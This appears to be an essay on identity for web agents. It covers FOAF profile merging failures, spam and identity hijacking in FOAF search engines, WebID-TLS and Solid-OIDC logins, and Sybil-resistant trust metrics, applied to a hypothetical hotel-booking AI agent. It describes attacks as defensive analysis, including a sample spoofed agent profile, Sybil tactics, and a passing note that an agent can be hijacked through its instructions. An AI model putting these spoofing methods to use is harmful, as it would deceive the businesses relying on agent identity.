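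**People wanted privacy.** Ding and colleagues found that 84% of the non-blog files gave a hashed email address while only 38% gave a readable one, which they took as a sign of concern about privacy. Newfield did not want to reveal users' addresses either, but might have agreed to publish the hashes. In reply, Dan Brickley mentioned a plan to mix extra data into the hash to make addresses harder to guess. This evidence suggests that privacy affected what people published, but it can't show how many people decided to publish nothing. Defaults also mattered a great deal. A date of birth appeared in 71% of the LiveJournal files that Ding and colleagues examined, but it wasn't among the ten most common properties in the handmade files.

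FOAF asked people to describe themselves and link to their friends, and *technical and privacy challenges* observes that millions of people were already doing this on the central social networks Friendster, Orkut and LinkedIn. Those companies had little reason to give the data away. Ding and colleagues mention that LinkedIn used FOAF but did not make its files public. *Sampling Labelled Profile Data for Identity* later described LiveJournal as the only popular network that supported FOAF, alongside some small ones.

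The popularity of the central networks also weakens the two explanations before it. Millions of people were willing to spend an evening typing in their details, and to show them to strangers, when their friends used the same network. This makes the lack of readers the most convincing of the four explanations. It also partly explains why the central networks succeeded, since people wrote their profiles where somebody would read them.

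### Which of these would affect agents

Keeping an agent's profile current should take little effort. Northgate's software could automatically write a new profile, with a new version number, whenever the company changed its purchasing agent. A company like Northgate also has a website where it can publish the file. A person whose assistant books restaurants may not have one, and would probably use an address belonging to the company that sells the assistant. As with LiveJournal, one company would then decide which facts appear in millions of profiles and whether those profiles stay online.

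Agent profiles would still raise privacy concerns, though different ones. An agent has no birthday to keep private, but its profile should name an operator, and the operator of a personal assistant is a private individual. Links between profiles could also be sensitive for companies. If Northgate's agent listed every hotel agent it dealt with, competitors could identify Northgate's suppliers.

Central platforms could make public profiles unnecessary for many agents. If Northgate and Harbour Travel both ran their agents on the same platform, Harbour could get the buyer's identity from the platform. It would need a published profile only when dealing with an unfamiliar agent from outside the platform.

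Automation does least to solve the lack of readers, because making a file easy to write doesn't make anyone fetch it. But agents have one advantage over the bloggers of 2004, whose FOAF profiles would be useful only if someone later built applications for them. Harbour already has a reason to read Northgate's profile before it takes forty rooms off sale. If Harbour refused to hold rooms for any agent without a profile, Northgate would publish one the same day.

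Harbour can keep that rule only if enough of its customers already have profiles, or if it can do without the customers who don't. It also has to write software that can process the profiles, and it would be tempted to do what Fitzpatrick did and support only the terms that the few largest publishers use. So the number of published files, whether FOAF profiles or the Agent Cards of today's A2A agents, is weak evidence that the system works. It would be more useful to measure how often the recipient of a request looks up the sender's profile and decides differently because of it.

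## False and wrongly merged identities in a FOAF search engine

Readers of FOAF profiles had to decide for themselves which ones to believe. Michael Brunnbauer's search engine, foaf-search.net, had to automate that decision. It crawled FOAF files and merged descriptions that shared a key such as a mailbox, and by August 2010 it covered about 4 million people, organisations and places, according to Brunnbauer (2010). *Re: Squaring the HTTP-range-14 circle* (Brunnbauer, 2011), posted to a W3C mailing list the following June, described what had been going wrong.

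Bad records in such an index have four different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest error | A site's members leave the email box empty, and the site gives them all the same hash |
| False claims about oneself | A website generates profiles of people who don't exist |
| False claims about others | Somebody publishes a file declaring that everyone called Dave is the same person |
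| Deliberate use of another's identifier | An attacker lists a reputable company's homepage as its own |

Brunnbauer had met or narrowly avoided the first three. The fourth was still mostly a prediction.

### One person with thousands of names

On the day of Brunnbauer's message, foaf-search.net had spent hours merging thousands of different people into one. They all had the hash of an empty email address in their files. FOAF's merge rule forces this result:

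1. A blogging site asks a new member for an email address, and the member leaves the box empty.
2. The site's software hashes `mailto:` with nothing after it, which gives a string beginning `08445a31`.
3. It writes the string into the member's profile as `foaf:mbox_sha1sum`.
4. A second member also leaves the box empty and gets the same string.
5. The two profiles now share a key, so the two members must be the same person.
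6. The same goes for everyone else who left the box empty, on this site or any other.

In *Weaving the Pedantic Web*, Hogan, Harth and colleagues found 986 entries with this hash in an April 2009 crawl that collected fewer than 55,000 valid files. Pairing each entry with every entry, including itself, gives 986², or about 972,000, "same as" statements. If eight statements mention each entry, copying them across the pairs produces another 7.8 million statements.

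Bad values can also form chains. If Ana and Ben give the same chat name, and Ben and Carla give the same homepage, all three become one person, although Ana and Carla have no value in common. Hogan, Harth and Decker (2007), in *Performing Object Consolidation on the Semantic Web Data Graph*, found 85,803 entries merged in this way, because many LiveJournal members had typed "ask", "none" or "?" where the site wanted a chat name. An index can't simply reject huge merges, though. The next largest in the same data correctly joined 32,390 entries, which all described Team Vox, an account that every user of the blogging site Vox had as a contact.

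Foaf-search.net normally ignored the hash of an empty email address, but a developer had forgotten that check when updating the software. Brunnbauer had also stopped merging people by homepage or blog because he feared that people shared pages or filled in forms carelessly. He had to start using blogs again because LiveJournal's files identified a member's friends only by their blog addresses. Hogan, Harth and Decker had decided not to merge people by blog, because LiveJournal also listed shared community blogs, and merging on those turned a whole community into one person.

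### Jim Hendler, also known as Norman Walsh

A single wrong value can also merge two people's identities. When Ding and colleagues combined everything their crawler had found under the email address of Jim Hendler, a computer scientist, the result had three names: Jim Hendler, Norman Walsh and Norm Walsh. They traced the error to a file on a server in Bristol that belonged to neither man. The file gave Walsh's email hash in the wrong place, which connected the two men's descriptions.

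Hendler's and Walsh's own files were not at fault, so they could not have fixed this by editing them. The same happened to Dan Brickley, one of FOAF's founders. In *Scalable and Distributed Methods for Entity Matching, Consolidation and Disambiguation*, Hogan, Zimmermann and colleagues found him merged with Domenico Gendarmi because someone else's file listed one of Brickley's email hashes for Gendarmi. Tuffield (2011), who had written a checker for FOAF files, blamed some shared hashes on people copying and pasting while writing profiles by hand.

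A person who discovers a bad merge can at least object to it. Two researchers named Sergio Fernández took part in the same conference in 2006, and the conference's published data treated them as one person. One of them stated in his FOAF file that he was not the other. Such a statement helps only if the index looks for it and gives it priority over the merge.

### Invented people and false statements about real ones

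Brunnbauer's list also included a website, fakefriends.me, that made up people on demand and published FOAF data about them for crawlers to collect. Another site did the same with an endless supply of obscure industrial bands. The list also included blogs running on Elgg, a program for social networking sites. Spammers had either taken over or created almost every one that the crawler reached. Brunnbauer gave no counts, so it is unclear how much of the index was fake.

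These problems can occur without a faulty merge. An invented person can have a unique mailbox and homepage, so an index that follows FOAF's rules will add that person as a new entry. The captured blogs are worse in one respect, because links from the real owner's friends may still lead to them.

The file about people called Dave contained a false claim about other people. Brunnbauer found the file before the crawler did. *Linked Data Spam Vectors* (Davis, 2009) described simpler versions, such as a published statement that the city of London is named "Buy more Wensleydale". Anyone can write a statement about any URI, so a spammer would choose URIs that many people look up.

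### Taking over a reputable agent's record

Davis also predicted an attack called "identity assumption". A spammer describes something with an advertisement in its title, then uses `owl:sameAs`, a property stating that two URIs name the same thing, to equate it with the Beatles or Harry Potter. Software that combines everything about the Beatles will then include the advertisement. Davis noted that spammers could also do this with inverse functional properties.

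An attacker could use a homepage to get an AI agent's identity wrongly merged with another. Suppose Northgate's purchasing agent has a good reputation and its profile includes the lines below. The property `ex:serviceAddress`, invented for this example, gives the web address where an agent receives messages.

```
<https://northgate.example/agents/buyer>
    foaf:homepage <https://northgate.example/agents/buyer.html> ;
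    ex:serviceAddress <https://northgate.example/api/buyer> .
```

The attacker publishes a profile on another site:

```
<https://quickrooms.example/bot>
    foaf:homepage <https://northgate.example/agents/buyer.html> ;
    ex:serviceAddress <https://quickrooms.example/api> .
```

An index crawls both files and merges the two agents because they give the same homepage. The merged record has Northgate's name, operator and reputation, along with two service addresses. If Harbour Travel uses the index to find where to send the confirmation for forty rooms, it may send the booking codes to the attacker. The attacker could also use the Quickrooms address to request rooms. Harbour would look up that address, find Northgate's record and grant the hold.

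The attacker needs only the address of a public web page. Choosing the most common value wouldn't protect Harbour either, because an attacker could publish the Quickrooms address in a thousand files and outvote Northgate. Foaf-search.net picked a person's main name this way, and Brunnbauer admitted it was "surely not the best possible solution".

There is little evidence that anyone did this to FOAF profiles. Hogan, Zimmermann and colleagues thought their May 2010 crawl of nearly 4 million files probably contained no significant deliberate spam. But there was also little to gain from it, and Davis took the lack of attacks as a sign that linked data wasn't yet successful enough to be worth spamming. A record that can redirect payments or booking codes is a much better target.

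### Blacklists and statistical matching

A blacklist contains values that the index ignores when merging. Tuffield's contained several hashes and the homepages of Google and the BBC. Hogan, Zimmermann and colleagues built a list of 41 values by trial and error, inspecting the largest merges and the most common values. They then checked 1,000 pairs of merged identifiers by hand and judged 968 correct and 23 wrong, but could not decide on the other nine.

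That is a good result for such a short list, but somebody has to maintain it, and it can't include mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. The list missed some nonsense chat names from Opera's website that merged as many as 205 users into one. The researchers also used a second check to split up merged records that contained contradictions. Because the Opera users had different genders, this check divided them into one man and one woman.

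A blacklist doesn't help against the Quickrooms attack, because Northgate's homepage is a legitimate value and ignoring it would also prevent correct merges.

Another remedy is statistical matching, which Price and colleagues had proposed in 2004. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Linking FOAF Instances*, Sleeman and Finin (2010) trained a classifier on 500 pairs of profiles, half of which described the same person. It compared names, mailboxes, blogs, contacts and other properties, and treated a shared key as evidence rather than proof. Its accuracy was 98.7% on 1,000 easy pairs but only 63.41% on 50 hard ones. The score on easy pairs is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers' software labelled some pairs as matches when they had the same mailbox, and the classifier also used mailboxes as evidence.

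A later version combined the classifier with logical rules, including one that assumed that anyone you know is not you. Sleeman and Finin reported in *Computing FOAF Co-reference Relations with Rules and Machine Learning* that, in the larger of two experiments, the classifier had a precision of 0.958 and a false positive rate of 0.128. That false positive rate could be a serious problem in a large index, where most pairs describe different people. If only 10 of 1,000 candidate pairs were true matches, it would produce about 127 wrong matches among the other 990.

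Sleeman and Finin reduced the harm from mistaken matches by replacing "same as" with a weaker link, which lets software combine two descriptions for some purposes and keep them apart for others. The weaker link also helps when the match is correct. For example, Li Ding had an old profile from Stanford and a newer one listing a job as a research scientist at another university. Merging them fully would falsely imply that Ding had been a research scientist at Stanford.

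Matching can make up for honest omissions, but an attacker can fake the details it relies on. Quickrooms could copy Northgate's whole profile and change only the service address, and the two profiles would look extremely similar.

### Checking where each statement came from

The best defence against hijacking starts with storing the source of every statement, as in the table of facts about Ana. Each record is then a "quad", an RDF statement plus the address of the file it came from. Ding and colleagues described storing sources as common practice among FOAF developers, and Bos (2010) pointed out that it lets an index collect data first and leave the choice of trusted sources until later.

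Storing the source of each statement takes more storage, because the same statement from two files becomes two records. The 2010 crawl contained 947 million distinct statements but 1.106 billion distinct quads (statements with their sources), about 17% more. Storing the source also doesn't settle whether to believe it. Glaser (2010) objected that these techniques work only if you have some idea of where statements can and can't come from. A list of approved sources would provide that, and Davis thought it could counter most of the attacks, but such lists are hard to scale.

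A simpler rule is to accept statements about a URI only from the file that software gets by looking up that URI. Hogan and his co-authors applied a rule like this to definitions of classes and properties, but not to statements about people. They did so after finding a file that redefined a basic RDF term and affected almost everything on the web of data.

Harbour has to apply the rule after the index merges agents as well as before. Both lines in the Quickrooms profile are about the Quickrooms URI and come from the file at that URI, so they pass the first check. The false service address enters Northgate's record only when the index merges the two agents. After the merge, Harbour should accept a service address for Northgate's agent only if the original statement was about Northgate's URI and came from Northgate's file. The index must therefore keep the original subject of each statement.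 Hogan, Zimmermann and colleagues stored six fields per statement, including the original subject, so that they could undo bad merges later.

This check keeps the Quickrooms address out of Northgate's record, whether the attacker uses `owl:sameAs` or writes a statement directly about Northgate's URI, because neither would come from Northgate's file. The Dave file would fail for the same reason.

Under this rule, the index loses whatever other people contribute. Tom Webb could no longer add Ana's blog to her record, and people who had never written a profile would disappear. The rule would have been useless for most of the FOAF web anyway, since only about 13,000 of the 56.6 million people in Hogan, Harth and Decker's data had a URI. Operators can give their agents URIs from the beginning. But Harbour might still want to see another hotel's complaint that Northgate hadn't paid, and Northgate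 is unlikely to publish one. The rule makes sense for facts that Northgate decides, such as the service address, but complaints need separate treatment.

Suppose the attacker removes Northgate's homepage from the Quickrooms profile, invents an operator and adds that the agent always pays within thirty days. All these statements pass the source check because they are about the attacker's own URI and come from the attacker's own file. The profiles from fakefriends.me would also pass, as would statements from a spammer who had taken over somebody's blog, because the spammer controls the file at that address. An operator can exaggerate an AI agent's skills in the same way.

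## WebID and proof that an agent controls its profile

Harbour Travel can learn what Northgate has published about its purchasing agent by checking which file a statement came from, but this check doesn't establish whether the program now asking for forty rooms is that agent.

Story (2009) recalled that in April 2008 a group of developers found "a very neat trick" for using existing standards to tie a connection to a FOAF profile. They called it FOAF+SSL, after SSL, the older name for the encryption on `https` connections (now TLS). Henry Story, Bruno Harbulot, Ian Jacobi and Mike Jones published the protocol in a workshop paper in *Trust and Privacy on the Social and Semantic Web* (Hausenblas, Kärger and colleagues, 2009). Its later version is WebID-TLS. A WebID is a web address that names a person, organisation or device and leads to its profile. The fullest description is *WebID-TLS* (Inkster,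 Story and Harbulot, 2014), a W3C community group draft that never became a standard.

### The login, message by message

Northgate only has to set this up once. Its software generates a key pair, keeps the private key, and puts the public key in two places. The first is a certificate, a small signed file that links a public key to a name. Normally a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, signs a certificate to vouch for its contents. Here Northgate's software signs it instead, and the name is the agent's URI.

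The other place is the agent's profile:

```
<https://northgate.example/agents/buyer>
    a foaf:Agent , prov:SoftwareAgent ;
    cert:key [ a cert:RSAPublicKey ;
               rdfs:label "purchasing agent, March 2026" ;
               cert:modulus "cb24ed85..."^^xsd:hexBinary ;
               cert:exponent 65537 ] .
```

The modulus and the exponent are the two numbers that make up an RSA public key, and the modulus here is cut short. The login then goes like this:

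1. Northgate's agent opens an encrypted connection to Harbour's server, which proves its own identity with an ordinary server certificate.
2. The agent requests the group-booking page. Harbour's software sees that this page needs a login.
3. Harbour's server asks for a certificate and accepts one from any issuer.
4. The agent sends its certificate and uses the private key to sign data from this connection. Harbour's server checks the signature with the public key in the certificate.
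5. Harbour's server reads the URI in the certificate. So far this is only a claim.
6. Harbour's server fetches the profile at that URI and looks for the same public key. If the key is there, the login succeeds.
7. Harbour's software decides whether this agent may make group bookings.

An attacker can easily make a certificate that contains Northgate's URI, but step 6 fails because the attacker's key isn't in Northgate's profile. If the attacker copies Northgate's real certificate instead, step 4 fails because the attacker doesn't have the private key.

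Story and his co-authors derive step 6 from FOAF software's rule for merging records of people who share a mailbox. They treat "has the private key for" as an inverse functional property, so if the connecting program and the agent in the profile both have the private key for the same public key, they are the same agent. This works better than a mailbox because the program must prove it holds the private key, whereas anyone can type in an email address. An index that merged profiles just for listing the same public key would lose that advantage, since an attacker could copy Northgate's public key into another profile.

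Step 7 is separate from the rest. In the paper's example, Juliet's server has to decide whether Romeo may see her location, so it crawls outwards from her FOAF file to find where he is in her network of friends. Harbour could do something similar if its profile listed Lakeside Hotels as a partner and Lakeside's profile listed Northgate's agent as a customer. Harbour's server could follow those two links, find the URI that the agent has just logged in with, and allow the booking without Northgate having to open an account with Harbour.

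### What a successful login proves

A successful login proves that the program logging in can use a private key that matches a public key in the profile at the URI it gave. Jacobi, Story and colleagues said in their 2009 talk, *FOAF+SSL*, that the protocol "only establishes control of a URI".

Logging in as the agent doesn't quite prove control of its profile. Someone who steals the agent's private key can log in as the agent but can't edit its profile. An administrator of Northgate's website who has never seen that key can add a second key to the profile and log in with that.

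The login would stop the Quickrooms bot from making requests as Northgate's agent. But the bot could still log in under its own URI, and everything in its profile could be false. Inkster and colleagues warn that the contents of a profile are "only a self assertion by the WebID owner". They suggest that a profile on the website of a publicly listed company may be legally binding, which would give Harbour some recourse if Northgate lied about its payment terms. This would not help against an attacker who registered `north-gate.example`, published a profile that named Northgate as the operator, and logged in with a valid key.

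Nor does the login prevent a Sybil attack, since a script can generate a thousand profiles, each with a working key.

An honest operator can use `owl:sameAs` to declare that two of its profiles describe the same agent. Story and his co-authors would accept the declaration only if both profiles contain it. An attacker's claim that its own profile describes Northgate's agent would therefore fail, because Northgate's profile would not contain it.

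### Domain names, web hosts and server certificates

The FOAF+SSL paper says the protocol removes the need for hierarchical authorities to assert identity. This is true of the client's certificate, but Harbour still has to know that it fetched Northgate's real profile, which depends on three other parties.

The first is whoever runs the domain name system for `northgate.example`. If an attacker can redirect the name to another server, Harbour may fetch a false profile containing the attacker's key. `https` makes this much harder, because the false server would also need a certificate for Northgate's domain. But if a certificate authority wrongly issued one, the attack could still work.

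Security also depends on the web host, because anyone who can change the file can add a key. A signature on the file, as in signed A2A Agent Cards, could reveal tampering, provided Harbour already knew which key to trust. The host can also see who fetches the profile. Inkster and colleagues note that this lets it track where the profile's owner logs in, so an outside host could work out which hotels Northgate's agent was approaching.

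### Why it didn't spread among people

WebID-TLS was meant to make logging in easier by removing the need for passwords and new accounts. The FOAF+SSL paper counted two connections per login, compared with six for OpenID, another login system based on web addresses. Users could create a certificate with one click, using an HTML element called `keygen` that made the browser generate a key pair. The website then added the public key to the user's profile and sent back a certificate.

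Using the certificate was much less pleasant. According to the W3C TAG, a group that reviews the web's architecture, the browser typically asked the user to pick a certificate but gave little information to help tell one from another. A second prompt then asked for permission to use the private key, often without making clear why. Early versions of Solid, a project that lets people keep their data in storage they control, used WebID-TLS and had the same certificate popup.

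People also had to manage their keys. Someone with a laptop and a phone would either copy a private key from one to the other or list two keys in the profile. If they lost the laptop, they would have to work out which key to delete, so Inkster and colleagues suggested labelling each one.

Browsers then dropped `keygen`, which relied on MD5, an outdated hashing algorithm, and could put keys into storage shared by every program on the computer without asking the user. *Intent to Remove* (Sleevi, 2016) proposed removing it from Chrome, where usage was 0.0028%, far below the 0.03% limit for such removals. Another developer objected that the figures might understate its importance, because 10,000 to 20,000 people at MIT relied on it but needed it only about once a year. Story replied that Solid was using it to build a secure social web. In *Agenda*, Tim Berners-Lee had already argued against removal,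 partly because a malicious site would find a built-in browser feature harder to imitate. The TAG agreed that `keygen` had no direct replacement yet but thought it was beyond repair. Mozilla later removed it from Firefox too.

The removal of `keygen` probably wasn't what stopped WebID-TLS from spreading. The certificate dialogs were already bad before then, and Microsoft's Edge had never supported `keygen`. Halpin, a critic of WebID-TLS, wanted its users to switch to Web Authentication, a newer browser standard. In reply, Story quoted a message that put the number of users at "a few dozen people".

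### Solid's replacement

Solid kept WebIDs but changed the login. Coburn, Pavlik and Zagidulin (2022), in *Solid-OIDC*, built the new version on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons. The user's profile no longer has to list a key. It names one or more login providers instead:

```
<#id> solid:oidcIssuer <https://login.example> .
```

The user logs in at the provider, which issues a signed token containing the user's WebID. A server that receives the token fetches the profile and checks that the profile names this provider. Without that check, the server would accept a token for anyone's WebID from any provider. The token also works only with a key held by the application that requested it, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

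Logging in with Solid-OIDC is familiar and avoids the certificate popup, but the user has to trust the provider, which could issue a token to somebody else. *Escaping from identity providers* (Macdonald, 2024) also describes the role of outside providers as a privacy concern. People can run their own provider, though few are likely to want to.

### When the client is a program

Most of the problems that made WebID-TLS unpleasant for people don't affect programs. An agent's software can generate a key without `keygen`, select the right certificate from its settings and sign without a prompt. Nathan (2010) quoted a developer's mailing-list remark from the same year that FOAF+SSL suited software agents better than OpenID, because simple command-line programs could use it directly, whereas OpenID involved redirections and forms. A Solid user in *Why deprecate direct webid-tls?* called WebID-TLS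 in browsers "a debacle" but thought it could still be a good option for communication between servers.

WebID-TLS servers renegotiated an open connection to ask for a certificate, so that people could read public pages before identifying themselves. HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's main protocol, doesn't allow this. This restriction is also less of an obstacle with agents, because Harbour could give them a separate address and request a certificate at the start of every connection.

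W3C is now developing something similar for programs. *LWS 1.0 Authentication Suite* (Coburn, 2026) describes logins for clients that can sign their own identity tokens, and W3C's editor's draft gives autonomous bots and server-side scripts as examples. The agent signs a token with its private key instead of presenting a TLS certificate. The work is at an early stage, since the storage protocol these logins are for was still a draft when Wright and Bremer (2026) published *Linked Web Storage Protocol 1.0* in November 2026.

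Even with automation, anyone who copies the purchasing agent's private key can log in as the agent until Northgate deletes the matching public key from the profile. After that, a server that has saved an older copy of the profile may keep accepting the stolen key. Inkster and colleagues therefore advise servers to get a recent copy before a sensitive transaction, and Harbour should do so before it holds forty rooms. Northgate can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the key in a hardware device that won't release it. But the device won't stop an attacker who hijacks the agent through its instructions, because the agent itself will log in and make the attacker's request.

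A lapsed domain is worse in one way, because the attacker doesn't have to steal anything. If Northgate goes out of business and forgets to renew `northgate.example`, a stranger can register it, get a valid server certificate, and publish a new profile and key at the agent's old URI. The stranger can then log in as the agent, which Harbour's records show has always paid on time. To guard against this, Harbour could save the key from earlier logins and be suspicious when it changes.

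Honest operators also change keys, since regular replacement, or rotation, limits how long a stolen key is useful. WebID handles this fairly well because the agent's name is separate from its keys. With some decentralised identifiers (DIDs), the name is made from the key, so a new key means a new name. To rotate a key under WebID, Northgate adds the new key to the profile, waits for other servers to update their copies, switches the agent over and deletes the old key. Northgate could also sign each new key with the previous one, which a stranger who had only bought the domain couldn't do. This would help Harbour distinguish a rotation from a change of owner.

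If a thousand copies of the purchasing agent share one key, Harbour can't tell them apart by their logins, and if the key is stolen from one copy, Northgate has to replace it on all of them. If each copy had its own key, Northgate could disable one copy without affecting the rest. But a 2,048-bit modulus takes 512 characters to write out, so a thousand of them would add more than half a million characters to the profile. Northgate would also have to edit the file whenever a copy started or stopped, which might be every few minutes.

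Solid's approach was designed for people but may suit this case better. Northgate could run its own login provider and name it in the profile. The provider would give each copy a short-lived token tied to that copy's own key. In Coburn's draft for OpenID logins, the example token lasts five minutes. The profile would stay small, Northgate could cut off a faulty copy by refusing it another token, and Harbour could tell two copies apart by their keys. The login provider would need the strongest protection, because anyone who took it over could issue tokens for every agent whose profile names it.

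## Fake identities and trust computed from links

Harbour Travel limits each customer to five free rooms. It can't reliably enforce that limit because, even when every agent logs in with a valid key, it can't tell whether eight agents belong to eight customers or to one.

Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, unless a central authority vouches that each name belongs to a different party, one party can always present several names to strangers on a network, except under conditions that no large system could realistically meet.

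### One machine with many names

Douceur's model assumes conditions that favor the defenders. Every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and everyone can use public-key cryptography. However, Harbour sees only the messages a remote party sends, and one machine can hold a thousand private keys and sign messages with each.

The only direct way to show that two names belong to two machines is to set a task that one machine couldn't do alone. Harbour could send each agent a different random number and a short deadline. The agent would have to find values that, when joined to its number and run through a hash function, give a result ending in a set number of zeros. Finding these values takes many attempts, but Harbour could check them with one calculation.

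Harbour has to make the puzzle easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with a thousand times that machine's computing power can pass as a thousand agents. Harbour also has to test everyone at the same moment, because otherwise the attacker can use one computer to solve puzzles for one name after another. A storage test is a little better, because Harbour could ask each agent to store a large file and keep requesting random excerpts from it. But the file would have to fill most of the agent's disk, leaving little room for other work.

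Douceur showed that Harbour also can't safely rely on other hotels' tests and accept any agent that enough of them vouch for. If Harbour requires ten others to vouch for an agent, an attacker who gets ten fake names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak machine can get many fake names accepted if the hotels run their tests at different times. With a thousand honest hotels, the attacker can show a different name to each group of ten and get a hundred names that ten honest hotels each vouch for.

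Such tests would work only if all parties had nearly identical resources, everyone tested everyone else at the same time, and each identity needed more parties to vouch for it than there were dishonest parties in the whole system. AI agents are especially unlikely to meet the first condition, since some run on phones and others in data centres.

An organisation that isn't an identity office can still act as the authority that Douceur's result calls for. Systems that identify machines by internet address or domain name already depend on ICANN, which coordinates those addresses and names. FOAF profiles do too, because their URIs contain domain names. But ICANN's system ensures only that each domain has one holder at a time, and the same party can hold many domains.

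### Advogato's limit on fakes

In *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, Levien (2004) rejected the conclusion that attacks like these make a central identity service necessary. He proposed letting fake identities exist but limiting how many could be accepted. He had built Advogato, a community website for free software developers, around this idea in 1999. Golbeck lists Advogato among the sites that exported their members' profiles as FOAF.

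Advogato's members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. These certificates are links, and the simplest way to use them is to count how many each account has received. That offers no protection, because six fake accounts that all certify one another have five certificates each. Counting only certificates from accounts already accepted is not much better. If an account needs five certificates to be accepted, an attacker can get five fakes accepted by fooling five honest members into certifying all of them, which takes only 25 mistaken certificates. Those five fakes can then get any number of other accounts accepted by certifying them.

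Levien's metric treats trust as something like water in pipes. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, had already proposed a metric based on network flow, and Advogato applied the idea to a whole group of accounts at once. The calculation works like this:

1. The site's operator picks a seed, an account that everyone is to trust from the start.
2. Each account gets a capacity, which depends on how many certificates separate it from the seed. On Advogato the seed had a capacity of 800, accounts one or two steps away had 200, and accounts three steps away had 50.
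3. Flow starts at the seed and moves along certificates. An account can receive no more flow than its capacity.
4. One unit of the flow that reaches an account goes down a drain, which marks the account as accepted. The account can pass on the rest to the accounts it has certified.
5. The software finds the largest total flow that can reach the drain. Every account that sends a unit there is accepted.

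An honest member who certifies an attacker's account is called "confused". For a confused member with a capacity of 4, the flow divides as follows:

```
up to 4 units arrive
    1 unit  -> drain (the member is accepted)
    3 units -> accounts the member has certified
```

Flow can reach the fakes only through confused members, because no other honest member has certified a fake. The fakes can pass flow among themselves, but they can't create any, and each fake that gets in uses up one unit. If *c* is a confused member's capacity, then:

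> number of fakes accepted ≤ the sum of (*c* − 1) over all confused members

Five confused members with a capacity of 4 can therefore let in at most 5 × 3 = 15 fake accounts. This limit holds however many accounts the attacker creates and however those accounts certify one another.

This limit can keep out honest people. A single seed with a capacity of 800 can never admit more than 800 accounts, so a fake may take a place that an honest newcomer would otherwise have had. Levien acknowledged that adding certificates to the network can change which accounts are accepted, although it never reduces how many are.

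### Why there has to be a starting point

The seed is a small central authority. Levien wrote Advogato's seed into the software and considered this a concern, even though it hadn't caused problems in practice.

Some such starting point is unavoidable. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied symmetric reputation systems, in which scores depend only on the pattern of links, so renaming the accounts would leave the scores unchanged. According to Traupman's summary, they found that every such system is theoretically vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

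Ruderman (2004) argues in *A comparison of two trust metrics* that a seed is needed. An attacker can create one fake for every real account and copy all the certificates between them. The two halves of the network then look identical, so a method that uses only the pattern of links must give the fake copy of the most trusted member the same score as the original. A seed makes the two halves distinguishable because the attacker can copy its links but can't make the software start from the copy.

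The seed can differ between users. Harbour could start from itself and the hotels it already trusts, while another hotel starts from its own partners. Neither would need permission from a central site, which suits FOAF's design. But they might reach different conclusions about the same agent.

### How well the limit held up

Ruderman also found a flaw in Advogato's guarantee. The limit depends on capacities after the attack, and the attacker can raise them. In Ruderman's example, the attacker fools one prominent member with a capacity of 400 and 400 obscure members with a capacity of 1 each. Going by those capacities, no more than 399 fakes should get in. But the prominent member certifies a fake, and the fake certifies all 400 obscure members. This moves them much closer to the seed, so their capacities rise to 25 each. The limit on fakes becomes 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999.

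The limit of fifteen fakes therefore holds only if the five members' capacities are still 4 after the attacker has added all the links. In the comments on Ruderman's *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Matt Brubeck objected that an attacker might persuade members to certify fakes but not to certify each other. Ruderman replied that the attack could go through a fake account, as in the example above, with at most four times the effort, and Brubeck agreed.

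PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages, avoids this flaw. It models a surfer who starts at a trusted page, follows links at random, and stops at each page with probability *p*. A page's score is the chance that the surfer stops there. Ruderman showed that if no walk starts at a fake page, the fakes' combined score is at most (1/*p* − 1) times the confused pages' combined score before the attack. With the usual *p* of 0.15, this limit is about 5.7 times that earlier score.

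Both guarantees depend on the members' judgement. Someone registered a fake Advogato account for Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, under his well-known initials, "rms". 288 members certified the account as a Master, and the metric gave it that rank too. One of those members was fairly sure that the account wasn't Stallman's but certified it anyway, on the grounds that Stallman deserved the credit.

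Levien reported very few trolls and little spam on Advogato, which had over 1,000 active accounts, and called this strong anecdotal evidence for its trust metric. His later chapter, *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, concludes that the metrics met their goals, but that good results depend on matching the theory's assumptions to how people use the site. Advogato was also a small site where attackers had little to gain beyond posting articles. They would have more reason to attack a system that could get them forty hotel rooms on a busy weekend.

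### Trust ratings in FOAF files

`foaf:knows` doesn't express trust, so Golbeck created the FOAF Trust Module, an extension that let people rate their trust in others from 1 (low) to 10 (high). Golbeck's 2005 paper in *Semantic Network Analysis* describes a network of about 2,000 people and 2,500 links built from such ratings in people's own FOAF files.

Golbeck's TidalTrust algorithm estimates how much one person would trust a stranger. Golbeck found that people who trusted each other highly tended to agree about third parties, and that estimates were less accurate over longer chains. TidalTrust therefore uses only the shortest chains between the two people and, among those, keeps the ones with the highest trust ratings. It then averages the ratings of the stranger given by people on those chains, giving more weight to those who are trusted more.

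Suppose Harbour rates Lakeside Hotels 9 and Seaview Hotels 3. Lakeside rates Northgate 8, and Seaview rates it 2. A simple average of the last two ratings gives Northgate a 5. TidalTrust gives it an 8, because it ignores Seaview when a stronger chain of the same length runs through Lakeside.

In Golbeck's FOAF network, TidalTrust's estimates differed from people's actual ratings by 1.09 points on average, compared with 1.43 for a simple average of everyone's ratings. On FilmTrust, a film review site with 500 members, the errors were 1.35 and 1.93. These are useful improvements in predicting honest opinions, but they don't measure how well the algorithm works when somebody is trying to cheat.

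The formula seems easy to cheat. Suppose Lakeside mistakenly rates the Quickrooms bot 9, and the bot gives a million fake agents a 10. The only chain from Harbour to each fake runs through Lakeside and the bot, so TidalTrust gives every fake a 10, which is higher than Northgate's score. Because TidalTrust starts from Harbour's own point of view, it keeps out fakes that have no link to anyone Harbour trusts. But it has no equivalent of Advogato's capacities, so one mistaken rating lets in any number of fakes.

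### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

An attack edge is a trust link from an honest identity to an attacker's identity. In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008) tried to limit fake identities based on the number of attack edges, without giving any account special status. Their links represent strong trust between people, such as colleagues or relatives, who agree on a shared secret key outside the system, for example by phone. Yu and colleagues also assume that each honest user has exactly one identity.

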